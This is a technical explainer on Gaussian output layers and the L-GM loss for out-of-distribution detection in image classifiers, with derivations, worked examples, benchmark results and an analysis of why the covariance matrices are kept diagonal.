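# Gaussian output layers for out-of-distribution detection, with learned or fixed covariance

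## Why would a classifier need Gaussians to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A Gaussian output layer is a final layer for a neural classifier that describes each class by a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve. Its score for a class is the log-likelihood, under that class's Gaussian, of the network's internal representation of the input. Comparing the scores classifies the input. Their absolute level measures whether the input resembles any of the classes, which the usual final layer does not measure. Researchers use this for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind the training data. Each Gaussian has a mean, which marks the centre of its class, and a covariance matrix, which gives the spread along each dimension and the correlations between dimensions. Designs differ most in the covariance,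 which a designer can fix before training, learn during training, or compute afterwards.

Most classifiers are built on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. In practice, a classifier can receive any kind of input. A network trained only on cats and dogs has to label an airplane as one or the other, and it may do so with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Such failures often give no warning. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016)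 gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that may keep issuing confident diagnoses for patients whom a doctor ought to see.

OOD detection overlaps with anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, and Salehi and colleagues note that people use the names interchangeably. A classifier with several classes must reject unfamiliar inputs while still classifying familiar ones correctly.

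### The softmax layer

Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn an input into a vector of $d$ numbers, the features $z$, which the penultimate layer outputs. The final layer then computes one linear score per class, also called a logit, from a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum:

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top z+b_k)}$$

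Softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes for any input, so there is no probability left for "none of these". They also depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. A softmax probability is therefore a relative ranking of the classes, not an absolute measure of confidence (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019, *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*).

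The exponential makes matters worse by turning a modest lead in the scores into a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the winning digit received an average probability of 91%. They still defended using softmax probabilities for detection, because in random pairs of a real digit and a noise image, the digit had the higher top probability 90% of the time. The largest softmax probability has been the standard baseline for OOD detection ever since, and any Gaussian method has to beat it.

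In a small experiment in *GIM*, Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) trained a network on three clusters of points in a plane and coloured the plane by the network's confidence. The network was highly confident in large regions that contained no training points. When a fourth, unseen cluster was placed in the region assigned to class 3, the network labelled it class 3 with high confidence. The straight boundaries of a softmax layer divide the entire feature space among the classes, so each class's region extends far beyond its training data.

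Most of the ways features can vary also don't affect a linear layer's output. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of every detector that uses only the logits, because the logits depend only on the part of the feature vector that lies along the classifier's weights. With 512 features and ten classes, the weights span at most ten directions, so the features can move along at least 502 others without changing any logit. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training images mainly in those directions.

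### The Gaussian log-density

Where softmax compares classes with each other, a density compares the features with the data. For class $c$ with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, the log-density of the features is

$$\log p(z\mid c)=-\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c-\tfrac12(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The constant $-\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$ depends only on the number of features and is the same for every class and every input.

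The log-determinant of the covariance measures how much volume the Gaussian spreads over. A density must integrate to one, so a wider Gaussian has a lower peak. If all $d$ standard deviations double, the density at the mean falls by a factor of $2^d$.

The last term contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance from the class mean in units of the class's spread. If the features are uncorrelated, it is the sum $\sum_j (z_j-\mu_{c,j})^2/\sigma_{c,j}^2$, where $\sigma_{c,j}^2$ is the variance of feature $j$ in class $c$. A displacement of 5 adds 0.25 to this sum along a feature with standard deviation 10, but 25 along a feature with standard deviation 1. If every variance is 1, the sum is the ordinary squared distance. Unlike a linear score, the Mahalanobis distance grows in every direction away from the mean, including directions that the softmax weights ignore.

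### How Gaussians with a shared covariance become a softmax

The two kinds of layer are closer than they look. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set out the link, which comes from classical statistics. Suppose that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that class $c$ makes up a proportion $\pi_c$ of the data. Bayes' rule gives

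$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\pi_c\,p(z\mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p(z\mid k)}$$

Multiplying out the squared distance splits the last term of the log-density into three pieces:

$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The piece $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ does not involve the class. Neither do the constant and the log-determinant, now that every class has the same $\Sigma$. All of these appear as common factors above and below the fraction line and cancel. What survives is a softmax over linear scores, with

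$$w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c$$

So a softmax layer can make exactly the same decisions as a set of Gaussians with shared covariance, but it does not provide the overall density of the features under the model, $\sum_k\pi_k\,p(z\mid k)$. This density would reveal an unfamiliar input, but it is the denominator in Bayes' rule and is divided out of the class probabilities.

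Although softmax can be derived from Gaussian features, a network trained with an ordinary softmax layer need not produce them. Lee and colleagues claim only that its features "might" follow such distributions. Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, plotted its two outputs, and found two clusters with clearly different shapes, which a single shared covariance would fit badly. Using the density therefore requires either fitting Gaussians to whatever features a trained network has, as Lee and colleagues did, or training the network so that its features are Gaussian.

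If each class has its own covariance, the term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}z$ no longer cancels and the scores become quadratic in the features. Statisticians call the shared case linear discriminant analysis and the separate case quadratic discriminant analysis. With separate covariances, the classifier can assign a point to the class whose mean is farther away. Suppose there is a single feature and two equally common classes, one with mean 0 and variance 1 and the other with mean 4 and variance 4. The classifier chooses the first class only between about −4.3 and 1.7. At −20 it chooses the second, although the first mean is nearer, because the wider Gaussian has the fatter tail. Mahalanobis distances alone are also no longer enough to choose a class, since the log-determinants now differ between classes and must be included in the score.

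### A worked example

Suppose there is one feature $x$ and two equally likely classes, with means 0 and 4 and a shared variance of 1. The formulas above give class 1 a score of 0 and class 2 a score of $4x-8$, so the log-odds in favour of class 2 are $4x-8$.

| Input | Log-odds for class 2 | Softmax probability of class 2 | Squared distance to the nearer mean | Log-density under the nearer class |
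|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −2.9 |
| $x=4$ | 8 | 0.9997 | 0 | −0.9 |
| $x=20$ | 72 | 1 minus about $5\times10^{-32}$ | 256 | −128.9 |

The input at $x=20$ lies sixteen standard deviations from the nearer mean. Its density is about $10^{-56}$, so no realistic sample from either class would contain it. The softmax still assigns class 2 a probability close to 1, higher than at $x=4$, the most typical member of class 2. Both values are correct, because the softmax probability assumes that the input belongs to one of these two classes, and class 2 is by far the better candidate.

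The input at 2 shows the opposite mistake. It is halfway between the classes, so its softmax probability is the lowest possible with two classes, yet it is only two standard deviations from each mean. A detector that rejects inputs with low softmax probabilities would reject this one and keep the one at 20. Li and colleagues found that real data can also cause this confusion between uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show objects from more than one class, and networks trained on ImageNet are markedly less certain about those pictures even though they belong to the training distribution.

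### What a density in feature space can miss

The case for Gaussians is weaker for a real network than for a single number, because the density describes the network's features, not the input. Training only requires the network to learn features that separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The cat and dog features overlapped heavily. A score computed from the Mahalanobis distance ranked a familiar image above a dog in 53.7% of random pairs, where chance would give 50%. No choice of covariance can recover a distinction that the features do not contain.

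They also object to density on theoretical grounds. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar density gives both tails the same low density, though the unfamiliar inputs lie mostly on the right. A model whose mean is far to the left fits the familiar data badly but separates the two groups better. The ideal detector would use the ratio between the unfamiliar and the familiar density, which nobody can compute without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Low density is therefore a sensible default for a designer without that knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular kind of OOD input.

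### How researchers measure detection

A detector gives each input a score and accepts those above a threshold. Lee and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positives and set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them. The share of OOD inputs it rejects is the true negative rate at 95%, or TNR95. The share it accepts is the false positive rate, FPR95, which equals 100% minus TNR95.

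AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

A detector can have a fairly high AUROC but a poor TNR95. Lee and colleagues tested the largest softmax probability on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. AUROC was 89.9%, but the detector rejected only 32.5% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold.

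FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because FPR95 depends on whether familiar or OOD inputs count as positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same if OOD inputs become the positives and the scores change sign. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark, treats OOD inputs as positives, so its false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones.

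Results also depend heavily on the OOD inputs in the test. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, separates near-OOD data, which differ from the training data only in class, from far-OOD data, which also differ obviously in style. *COOkeD* (2025) counts images of a familiar class as in-distribution even when their style differs, as with unusual lighting or poor quality, because the classifier ought to recognise them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use other small pictures of objects as near-OOD data, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD data.

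Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, but not always. When Zhang and colleagues used the largest softmax probability as the detection score, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 88.0% on near-OOD data and 90.7% on far-OOD data. For CIFAR-100, near-OOD data was easier to detect, at 80.3% against 77.8%. The gap was widest on ImageNet, at 76.0% for near-OOD and 85.2% for far-OOD, but there Zhang and colleagues had sorted the OOD datasets into near and far by how hard they were to detect, so the grouping itself created a gap in that direction.

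## How does a Gaussian output layer classify and train?

*Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* (Wan, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) replaces the softmax layer's linear scores with Gaussian ones and introduces a training loss for them, the large-margin Gaussian mixture (L-GM) loss. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussians, here one per class. The aim was a network that classifies more accurately than one trained with softmax and assigns a low likelihood to abnormal inputs.

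### From features to class probabilities

The layer receives the features $z$ and computes a score for each class, which is the log-density of the features under that class's Gaussian plus the log of the class's share of the data, $\pi_c$:

$$s_c=\log p(z\mid c)+\log\pi_c=-\delta_c-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c+\log\pi_c-\tfrac d2\log2\pi$$

Here $\delta_c=\tfrac12(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$ is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to the class mean $\mu_c$. By Bayes' rule, a softmax over the scores gives the class probabilities $P(c\mid z)$. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

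Wan and colleagues treat all classes as equally common and, for numerical reasons, make every covariance matrix diagonal. Because the $\pi_c$ are equal, the last two terms of the score are the same for every class and cancel in the softmax, which leaves $-\delta_c-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c$.

The means and variances are parameters, like the weights of a linear layer, and gradient descent can update them together with the rest of the network. With 512 features and ten classes, the layer has 5,120 mean entries and 5,120 variances. A linear layer with the same inputs and outputs has 5,120 weights and 10 biases.

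One can train the network with the usual cross-entropy loss, computed from these probabilities. For an example whose true class is $y$, the loss is $-\log P(y\mid z)$. It is 0 if the true class has probability 1, about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

### Why cross-entropy alone is not enough

A network can have a very low cross-entropy without having Gaussian features. With the earlier means of 0 and 4, a training example of class 2 at $x=20$ has a cross-entropy of about $5\times10^{-32}$, although it lies sixteen standard deviations from its own mean, so the loss does almost nothing to move it closer. If many training examples ended up this far from their means, a low density would no longer indicate an unfamiliar input.

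Cross-entropy can also push features away from their own mean. When all classes have identity covariance, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\bigl[-\log P(y\mid z)\bigr]=\sum_k P(k\mid z)\,\mu_k-\mu_y$$

With two classes, this gradient equals the probability of the wrong class times the vector from the correct class's mean to the wrong class's mean. Gradient descent moves the features in the opposite direction, away from the wrong mean. While the features are between the two means, this brings them closer to their own mean. Once they pass it, the steps shrink but keep the same direction, so the features move farther out, and the cross-entropy has no term that pulls them back.

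### The likelihood term

To keep the features near their means, Wan and colleagues add the negative log-likelihood of the features under the true class's Gaussian. Without the constant, the loss for one example is

$$L=-\log P(y\mid z)+\lambda\left(\delta_y+\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_y\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The bracket is the likelihood term. Unlike the cross-entropy, it does not depend on the other classes, so the example at $x=20$ now adds $128\lambda$ to the loss, because $\delta_y=16^2/2$. The log-determinant prevents an easy way out. Enlarging the variances would shrink $\delta_y$ without moving any features, but it would also raise the log-determinant.

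The likelihood term can't replace the cross-entropy either. A network could achieve a high likelihood by mapping every image to the same point and placing every class mean there, which would make classification impossible. Training therefore needs the cross-entropy to keep the classes apart and the likelihood term to keep each class compact.

The center loss, a similar penalty used earlier in face recognition, adds half the squared distance between the features and their class centre to an ordinary softmax loss. Wan and colleagues show that with identity covariances and equally common classes, their likelihood term equals the center loss plus a constant. But a network trained with center loss computes its linear class scores from inner products between features and weights, and its penalty from distances to separate centres. The Gaussian layer uses the same means and distances for both parts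 of the loss.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, set $\lambda$ to about 0.1 in most of their experiments. They explain that a small value is safer early in training, when a strong likelihood term could collapse the features to the origin before the network has learned to separate the classes.

### The margin

The "large margin" in the name refers to a handicap on the true class during training. Wan and colleagues multiply its distance term by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha\ge0$, and leave the other classes' terms alone. The full loss becomes

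$$L=-\log\frac{(\det\Sigma_y)^{-1/2}\,e^{-(1+\alpha)\delta_y}}{(\det\Sigma_y)^{-1/2}\,e^{-(1+\alpha)\delta_y}+\sum_{k\ne y}(\det\Sigma_k)^{-1/2}\,e^{-\delta_k}}+\lambda\left(\delta_y+\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_y\right)$$

An example therefore has to be clearly closer to its own mean than to any other for its loss to be small. If all covariances are the identity and $\alpha=1$, an example's distance from its own mean must be less than 71% of its distance from any other mean for the true class to get the highest score. In statistical learning, such a gap between the training classes usually improves accuracy on new data. The handicap requires knowing the true class, so it is used only in training, and the network classifies new examples with the ordinary scores.

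A Mahalanobis distance is never negative, so enlarging it always makes the task harder. A linear layer's score can have either sign, so the earlier large-margin softmax loss had to use a more complicated function of the angle between features and weights.

The margin also restrains distant features, but only a large $\alpha$ does so effectively. In the earlier example of two classes with means 0 and 4 and variance 1, class 1 has the higher score everywhere below 2 when there is no margin. With $\alpha=1$, an example of class 1 gets the higher score for its own class only between about −9.7 and 1.7. With $\alpha=0.01$, the range extends from about −802 to just under 2, so the margin hardly restricts distant features. Wan and colleagues chose smaller margins for datasets with more classes, because a larger $\alpha$ can make the loss harder to minimise. They used 1.0 for MNIST, 0.3 for CIFAR-10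 and 0.01 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, therefore, keeping features close to their means depends almost entirely on the likelihood term.

### What the gradients do

Write $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$ with the margin included. The gradients for the class means are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu_y}=\bigl[(1+\alpha)(1-p_y)+\lambda\bigr]\,\Sigma_y^{-1}(\mu_y-z),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu_k}=p_k\,\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\quad(k\ne y)$$

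Gradient descent moves the true class's mean towards the features and every other mean away from them. The mean of a wrong class moves in proportion to the probability that the network gave that class, so it barely moves if the probability was near zero. The inverse covariance divides each component of the move by that feature's variance.

The bracket in the first formula shows how the balance between the two parts of the loss changes during training. Early on, $p_y$ is often low and the cross-entropy dominates. If $p_y$ later reaches 0.999, with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the cross-entropy contributes 0.0013 to the bracket and the likelihood term contributes 0.1, about 77 times as much. The mean then settles close to the average of its class's features.

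The features receive the matching gradient, which moves them towards their own class's mean and away from the others, and backpropagation passes this on to the earlier layers. When the variances are learned and the network classifies an example confidently, a variance grows if the example's squared deviation from the mean along that feature exceeds it, and shrinks otherwise. Over many examples, it approaches the average squared deviation, which is the usual estimate of a variance.

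### A worked training step

Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes, and a training example of class 1 has features $z=(2,1)$. Let $\alpha=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.1$.

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Variances | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Half squared Mahalanobis distance, $\delta$ | 2.5 | 1 |
| Half the log-determinant | 0 | 0.69 |
| Score | −2.5 | −1.69 |
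| Probability | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Score with the margin | −3.25 | −1.69 |
| Probability with the margin | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The example is halfway between the means, but class 2 is more spread out along the first feature, so a displacement of 2 is less unusual for that class, and the network misclassifies the example.

The cross-entropy is $-\log 0.17$, or about 1.75. Without the margin it would be 1.18. The likelihood term is 2.5, or 0.25 after multiplying by $\lambda$, so the total loss is 2.00.

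For the mean of class 1, the bracket in the gradient is $1.3\times0.83+0.1\approx1.17$. With a step size of 0.1, the mean moves towards the example, from (0, 0) to about (0.23, 0.12). The mean of class 2 moves away from the example, from (4, 2) to about (4.04, 2.08). It moves less along the first feature than along the second, even though the example is farther from it along the first, because the variance of the first feature is 4.

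Training can move the features only by changing the earlier layers. Suppose those changes move them by the same rule, to about (1.72, 0.80). With the variances fixed, the ordinary probability of class 1 rises from 0.31 to 0.70, and the loss falls from 2.00 to 0.63. The example is now on the right side of the boundary, and both parts of the loss still pull it towards its class mean.

### Classification results

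Wan and colleagues compared the L-GM loss with softmax, center loss and the large-margin softmax loss. These are the error rates on test images, in percent, with the best margin they tried in each case:

| Dataset and network | Softmax | Center loss | Large-margin softmax | L-GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 convolutional layers, 100 features | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.43 | 5.32 | 5.79 | 4.96 |
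| CIFAR-100, 13 convolutional layers, augmented data | 21.60 | 21.05 | 20.98 | 20.76 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101, one crop per image | 23.5 | not tested | not tested | 22.7 |

The L-GM loss has the lowest error in every row, but the margin accounts for part of its advantage. On MNIST without a margin, its error was 0.49%, about the same as with center loss. This is consistent with the algebra, since the likelihood term is nearly identical to the center loss.

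The largest gap, on CIFAR-10, overstates the benefit. Wan and colleagues copied the softmax network's error rate of 6.43% from the paper that introduced ResNets, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), rather than training a softmax network themselves. That figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. Wan and colleagues also trained for 300 passes through the training set, compared with about 164 for the original ResNet, and used five times as much weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

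*Residual Networks of Residual Networks* (2016) gives an idea of the effect of longer training. It reports 5.43% error for an ordinary ResNet-110 with softmax and slightly different shortcut connections, trained for 500 passes. Against that network, L-GM's advantage shrinks from 1.47 percentage points to 0.47. The 500 passes favour softmax, so L-GM's true advantage is uncertain. The center loss network is a better comparison because Wan and colleagues trained it themselves, and L-GM's advantage over it is 0.36 points.

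On CIFAR-100 the benefit depended on data augmentation (randomly mirroring and cropping the training images). With augmentation, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 steadily lowered the error from 20.94% to 20.76%. The error at 0.1 was about the same as for large-margin softmax. Without augmentation, L-GM did best at $\alpha=0.2$, with an error of 23.04% against 25.61% for softmax, and did worse at 0.3. Wan and colleagues suspect that with only 500 training images per class, a wide gap between the training classes predicts accuracy on new images less reliably.

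The two ImageNet networks had the same training schedule, so the drop in error from 23.5% with softmax to 22.7% with L-GM is a fairer comparison. Both networks were probably somewhat undertrained, though. With predictions averaged over ten crops of each image, softmax had an error of 22.6% and L-GM 21.9%, but the softmax ResNet-101 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* had already reached 21.75% with ten crops.

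They also trained a face recognition network on about 494,000 photographs and tested it on deciding whether two pictures showed the same person. Accuracy was 99.20% with L-GM, 99.05% with center loss and 98.56% with softmax. Together, these experiments are good evidence that a Gaussian layer need not reduce accuracy, and weaker evidence that it improves on a well-trained softmax network.

### The test on adversarial images

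Wan and colleagues tested the likelihood on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. They altered all 10,000 MNIST test images this way and tried to tell the altered images from the originals, using networks trained with softmax, center loss and L-GM.

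The Gaussian layer did little to prevent misclassification. At $\epsilon=0.3$, the L-GM network misclassified 81.6% of the altered images, compared with 84.9% for softmax and 85.5% for center loss. Any benefit had to come from detecting that an image had been altered.

The detection score for the L-GM and center loss networks was $\exp(-\tfrac12\|z-\mu_{\hat y}\|^2)$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. This is the Gaussian density with identity covariance, without its constant factor. A softmax network has no such density, so its detection score was its highest linear score.

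They reported equal error rates of 37.7% for softmax, 10.2% for center loss and 3.1% for L-GM. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the share of normal images rejected equals the share of altered images accepted. At that threshold, the L-GM detector accepted 96.9% of normal images and rejected 96.9% of altered ones, which implies a TNR95 of at least 96.9% if the altered images are treated as OOD inputs.

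The softmax figure makes the Gaussian layer look better than it should, because a raw linear score is a crude substitute for a likelihood. Wan and colleagues give no equal error rate for the standard baseline, the largest softmax probability, but they plotted that probability for all three networks, and it separated normal from altered images best in the L-GM network. The comparison with center loss is more informative, because both networks used the same formula for the score. The drop from 10.2% to 3.1% suggests that the likelihood is more useful when the classifier uses the same distances, although the L-GM network's margin of $\alpha=1$ may also have contributed.

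An attacker who knows about the detector can try to produce features with a high likelihood. Wan and colleagues simulated this with a targeted version of the attack. They targeted the class with the second-highest probability and changed the pixels to reduce the full loss for that class, including the likelihood term. This pulls the features towards the target's mean, where the density is high. The equal error rate rose only to 4.3%. The attack took a single step, and an attacker who repeated it many times might well do better.

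None of this measures OOD detection. An adversarial 7 is still a 7, which the network should recognise, and the attacker used the network's gradients to change its features. Even without an attack, the features of a photograph of a house or an image of a letter may lie close to a digit's mean. Wan and colleagues did not test such images. *FOOD* (Amit, Levy and colleagues, 2020) later used the layer for OOD detection.

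The experiment also does not show whether learning a covariance helps. Wan and colleagues formulated the loss with a diagonal covariance for each class, but used the identity "for simplicity" when they computed the detection score. The score therefore ignored any unequal variances the network had learned, and the network may not have learned any. In *L GM loss*, the code that accompanies the paper, Zhong and Wan describe settings that fix every variance at 1, but they do not say whether the published experiments used these settings.

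## Why are the covariance matrices diagonal?

Wan and colleagues chose diagonal covariance matrices, which have one variance per feature and zeros everywhere else. They write that updating a full matrix by gradient descent is "feasible but may suffer from singularity problems". Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) chose diagonal matrices in *GLOD*, the first version of *FOOD*, to "avoid numerical instability". They add that these matrices make the inverse and the log-determinant simple to compute and let the network evaluate the Gaussians in parallel. Both papers give their reasons in only a sentence or two, but working through the details supports them.

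### How the inverse and log-determinant fail

The log-density needs the inverse and the log-determinant of each class's covariance matrix. Every covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular principal directions $v_j$, along which the deviations from the mean are uncorrelated. The variance along $v_j$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, and

$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=\sum_j\frac{\bigl(v_j^\top(z-\mu)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_j},\qquad \log\det\Sigma=\sum_j\log\lambda_j$$

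A matrix with an eigenvalue of zero is singular. The first sum then divides by zero and the second contains the logarithm of zero, so there is no density to compute.

A nearly singular covariance matrix can be inverted, but the distances computed from it are unreliable. If an eigenvalue is $10^{-8}$, a displacement of 0.01 along its direction adds 10,000 to the squared distance. If a rounding error raises the eigenvalue to $2\times10^{-8}$, the same displacement adds only 5,000. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the condition number, which for a covariance matrix is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Neural networks often compute with about seven significant digits, so at condition numbers above roughly $10^7$ the rounding errors can be as large as the smallest eigenvalue and may make it negative.

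Gradient descent can also produce a matrix that is not a covariance matrix. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.95. If a training step raises the covariance to 1.1, both variances are still positive, but the eigenvalues are now 2.1 and −0.1. A point offset from the mean by (1, −1) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of −20, and the determinant is negative, so it has no real logarithm.

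With a diagonal matrix, the principal directions are the feature axes and the eigenvalues are the feature variances $\sigma_j^2$. Inverting the matrix takes only $d$ reciprocals, and the log-determinant is $\sum_j\log\sigma_j^2$. An error in one variance does not spread to the other features. The matrix is a valid covariance whenever every variance is positive, which a designer can enforce separately for each variance.

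### Too many entries for the data

A full covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries. With 512 features, that is 131,328 per class, or about 13.1 million for 100 classes. Diagonal matrices have 512 entries per class, or 51,200 in all. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, and the full matrices would more than double a network of that size. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-101, full matrices would have 2.1 billion free entries.

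CIFAR-100 has too few training images to estimate a full covariance matrix for each class. Each class has 500 images, and the usual estimate is the average of $(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$ over them, where each term has rank one. The 500 deviations from the class mean $\mu$ add up to zero, so the estimate has rank 499 at most. The features have 512 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 13 independent directions, and the matrix has no inverse. Ahuja and colleagues raise the same problem for any layer with more features than training examples.

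Learning the matrix does not avoid this, because for given features the likelihood term pushes the matrix towards the same estimate. The training features do not vary in the 13 empty directions, so a smaller variance there adds no penalty. Each tenfold cut in the variance along one of these directions lowers the likelihood term by another 1.15, without limit. Randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images add some variation, but copies of one photograph tend to have similar features, so the variances may still become very small.

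Estimating a single variance takes far less data than estimating a full covariance matrix. If a feature is roughly Gaussian, its variance can be estimated from 500 images with a standard error of about 6%, however many other features there are.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough to avoid the rank limit, but the covariance estimate is still noisy. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, point out that a sample covariance is well-conditioned only if there are far more examples than features. If the 512 features were independent and all had variance 1, the true eigenvalues would all be 1, but random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues estimated from 5,000 images would range from about 0.46 to 1.74.

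Extra images also don't help if the features do not vary in every direction. Ndiour and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the 512 features in the outermost layer they examined had a rank of only 85, and 29 directions contained 99.5% of the variance.

### The cost of computing distances

If the inverse covariance matrix is stored, computing one squared distance with a full matrix takes about $d^2$ multiplications, or 262,000 for 512 features. With a diagonal matrix, the number is proportional to $d$, about 1,000 here. For 100 classes, the totals are 26 million and 100,000. A ResNet-18 needs more than 500 million multiplications to process one small image, so full matrices would add only about 5% at this size.

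Full covariance matrices are much harder to justify on ImageNet, where they would take 4.2 billion multiplications per image, over half of what the ResNet-101 itself needs. Training would take even more computation, because each update changes the matrices and the network must factorise them again. This takes about $d^3/3$ multiplications per matrix, or 2.9 trillion per training step for 1,000 classes. The diagonal layer instead needs about two million reciprocals and as many logarithms, which a graphics processor can compute in parallel.

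### Measured covariances

*IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) offers empirical support for diagonal matrices. It fits Gaussians to the features of ordinary DenseNet and ResNet-34 softmax classifiers after training. The paper reports that the full covariance matrices were often ill-conditioned and that most of their rows were diagonally dominant, meaning that the diagonal entry was at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. It concludes that a diagonal matrix is a favourable compromise.

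They published condition numbers for one network, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, at four depths:

| Features in the layer | Full matrix | Diagonal matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $2.8\times10^{10}$ | $1.0\times10^{3}$ |
| 108 | $3.5\times10^{6}$ | 30 |
| 150 | $3.1\times10^{5}$ | 14 |
| 342 | $3.5\times10^{21}$ | $7.6\times10^{20}$ |

The diagonal matrix is far better conditioned than the full matrix in the first three layers, but almost as badly conditioned in the last, where a Gaussian output layer would sit. Gomes and colleagues attribute this to variances close to zero. Similarly, Rippel and colleagues found that their diagonal score often failed on ResNet features because the network's ReLU activation function replaces negative values with zero, and some features were zero for all the normal images. With a diagonal matrix, the designer can easily fix this by dropping such features or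 setting a minimum variance.

The table also gives a reason to doubt that the correlations are negligible. In the first layer, the full matrix has a condition number 28 million times that of the diagonal one. The largest eigenvalue can explain only a small part of this, because it cannot exceed the sum of the 24 variances. The variance in some direction must therefore be less than 1/200,000 of the variance of the least variable feature. Only strong correlation can make a weighted combination of the features so nearly constant when each feature varies on its own. Diagonal dominance in most rows does not rule out such correlation.

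### What a diagonal model misses

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac1{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The point (1, 1), which follows the pattern, has a squared distance of $0.2/0.19\approx1.05$, while (1, −1), which breaks it, has a squared distance of $3.8/0.19=20$. Fewer than one in 20,000 familiar inputs would have a squared distance above 20. A diagonal model gives both points a squared distance of 2, because each feature is one standard deviation from its mean and the model leaves out their correlation.

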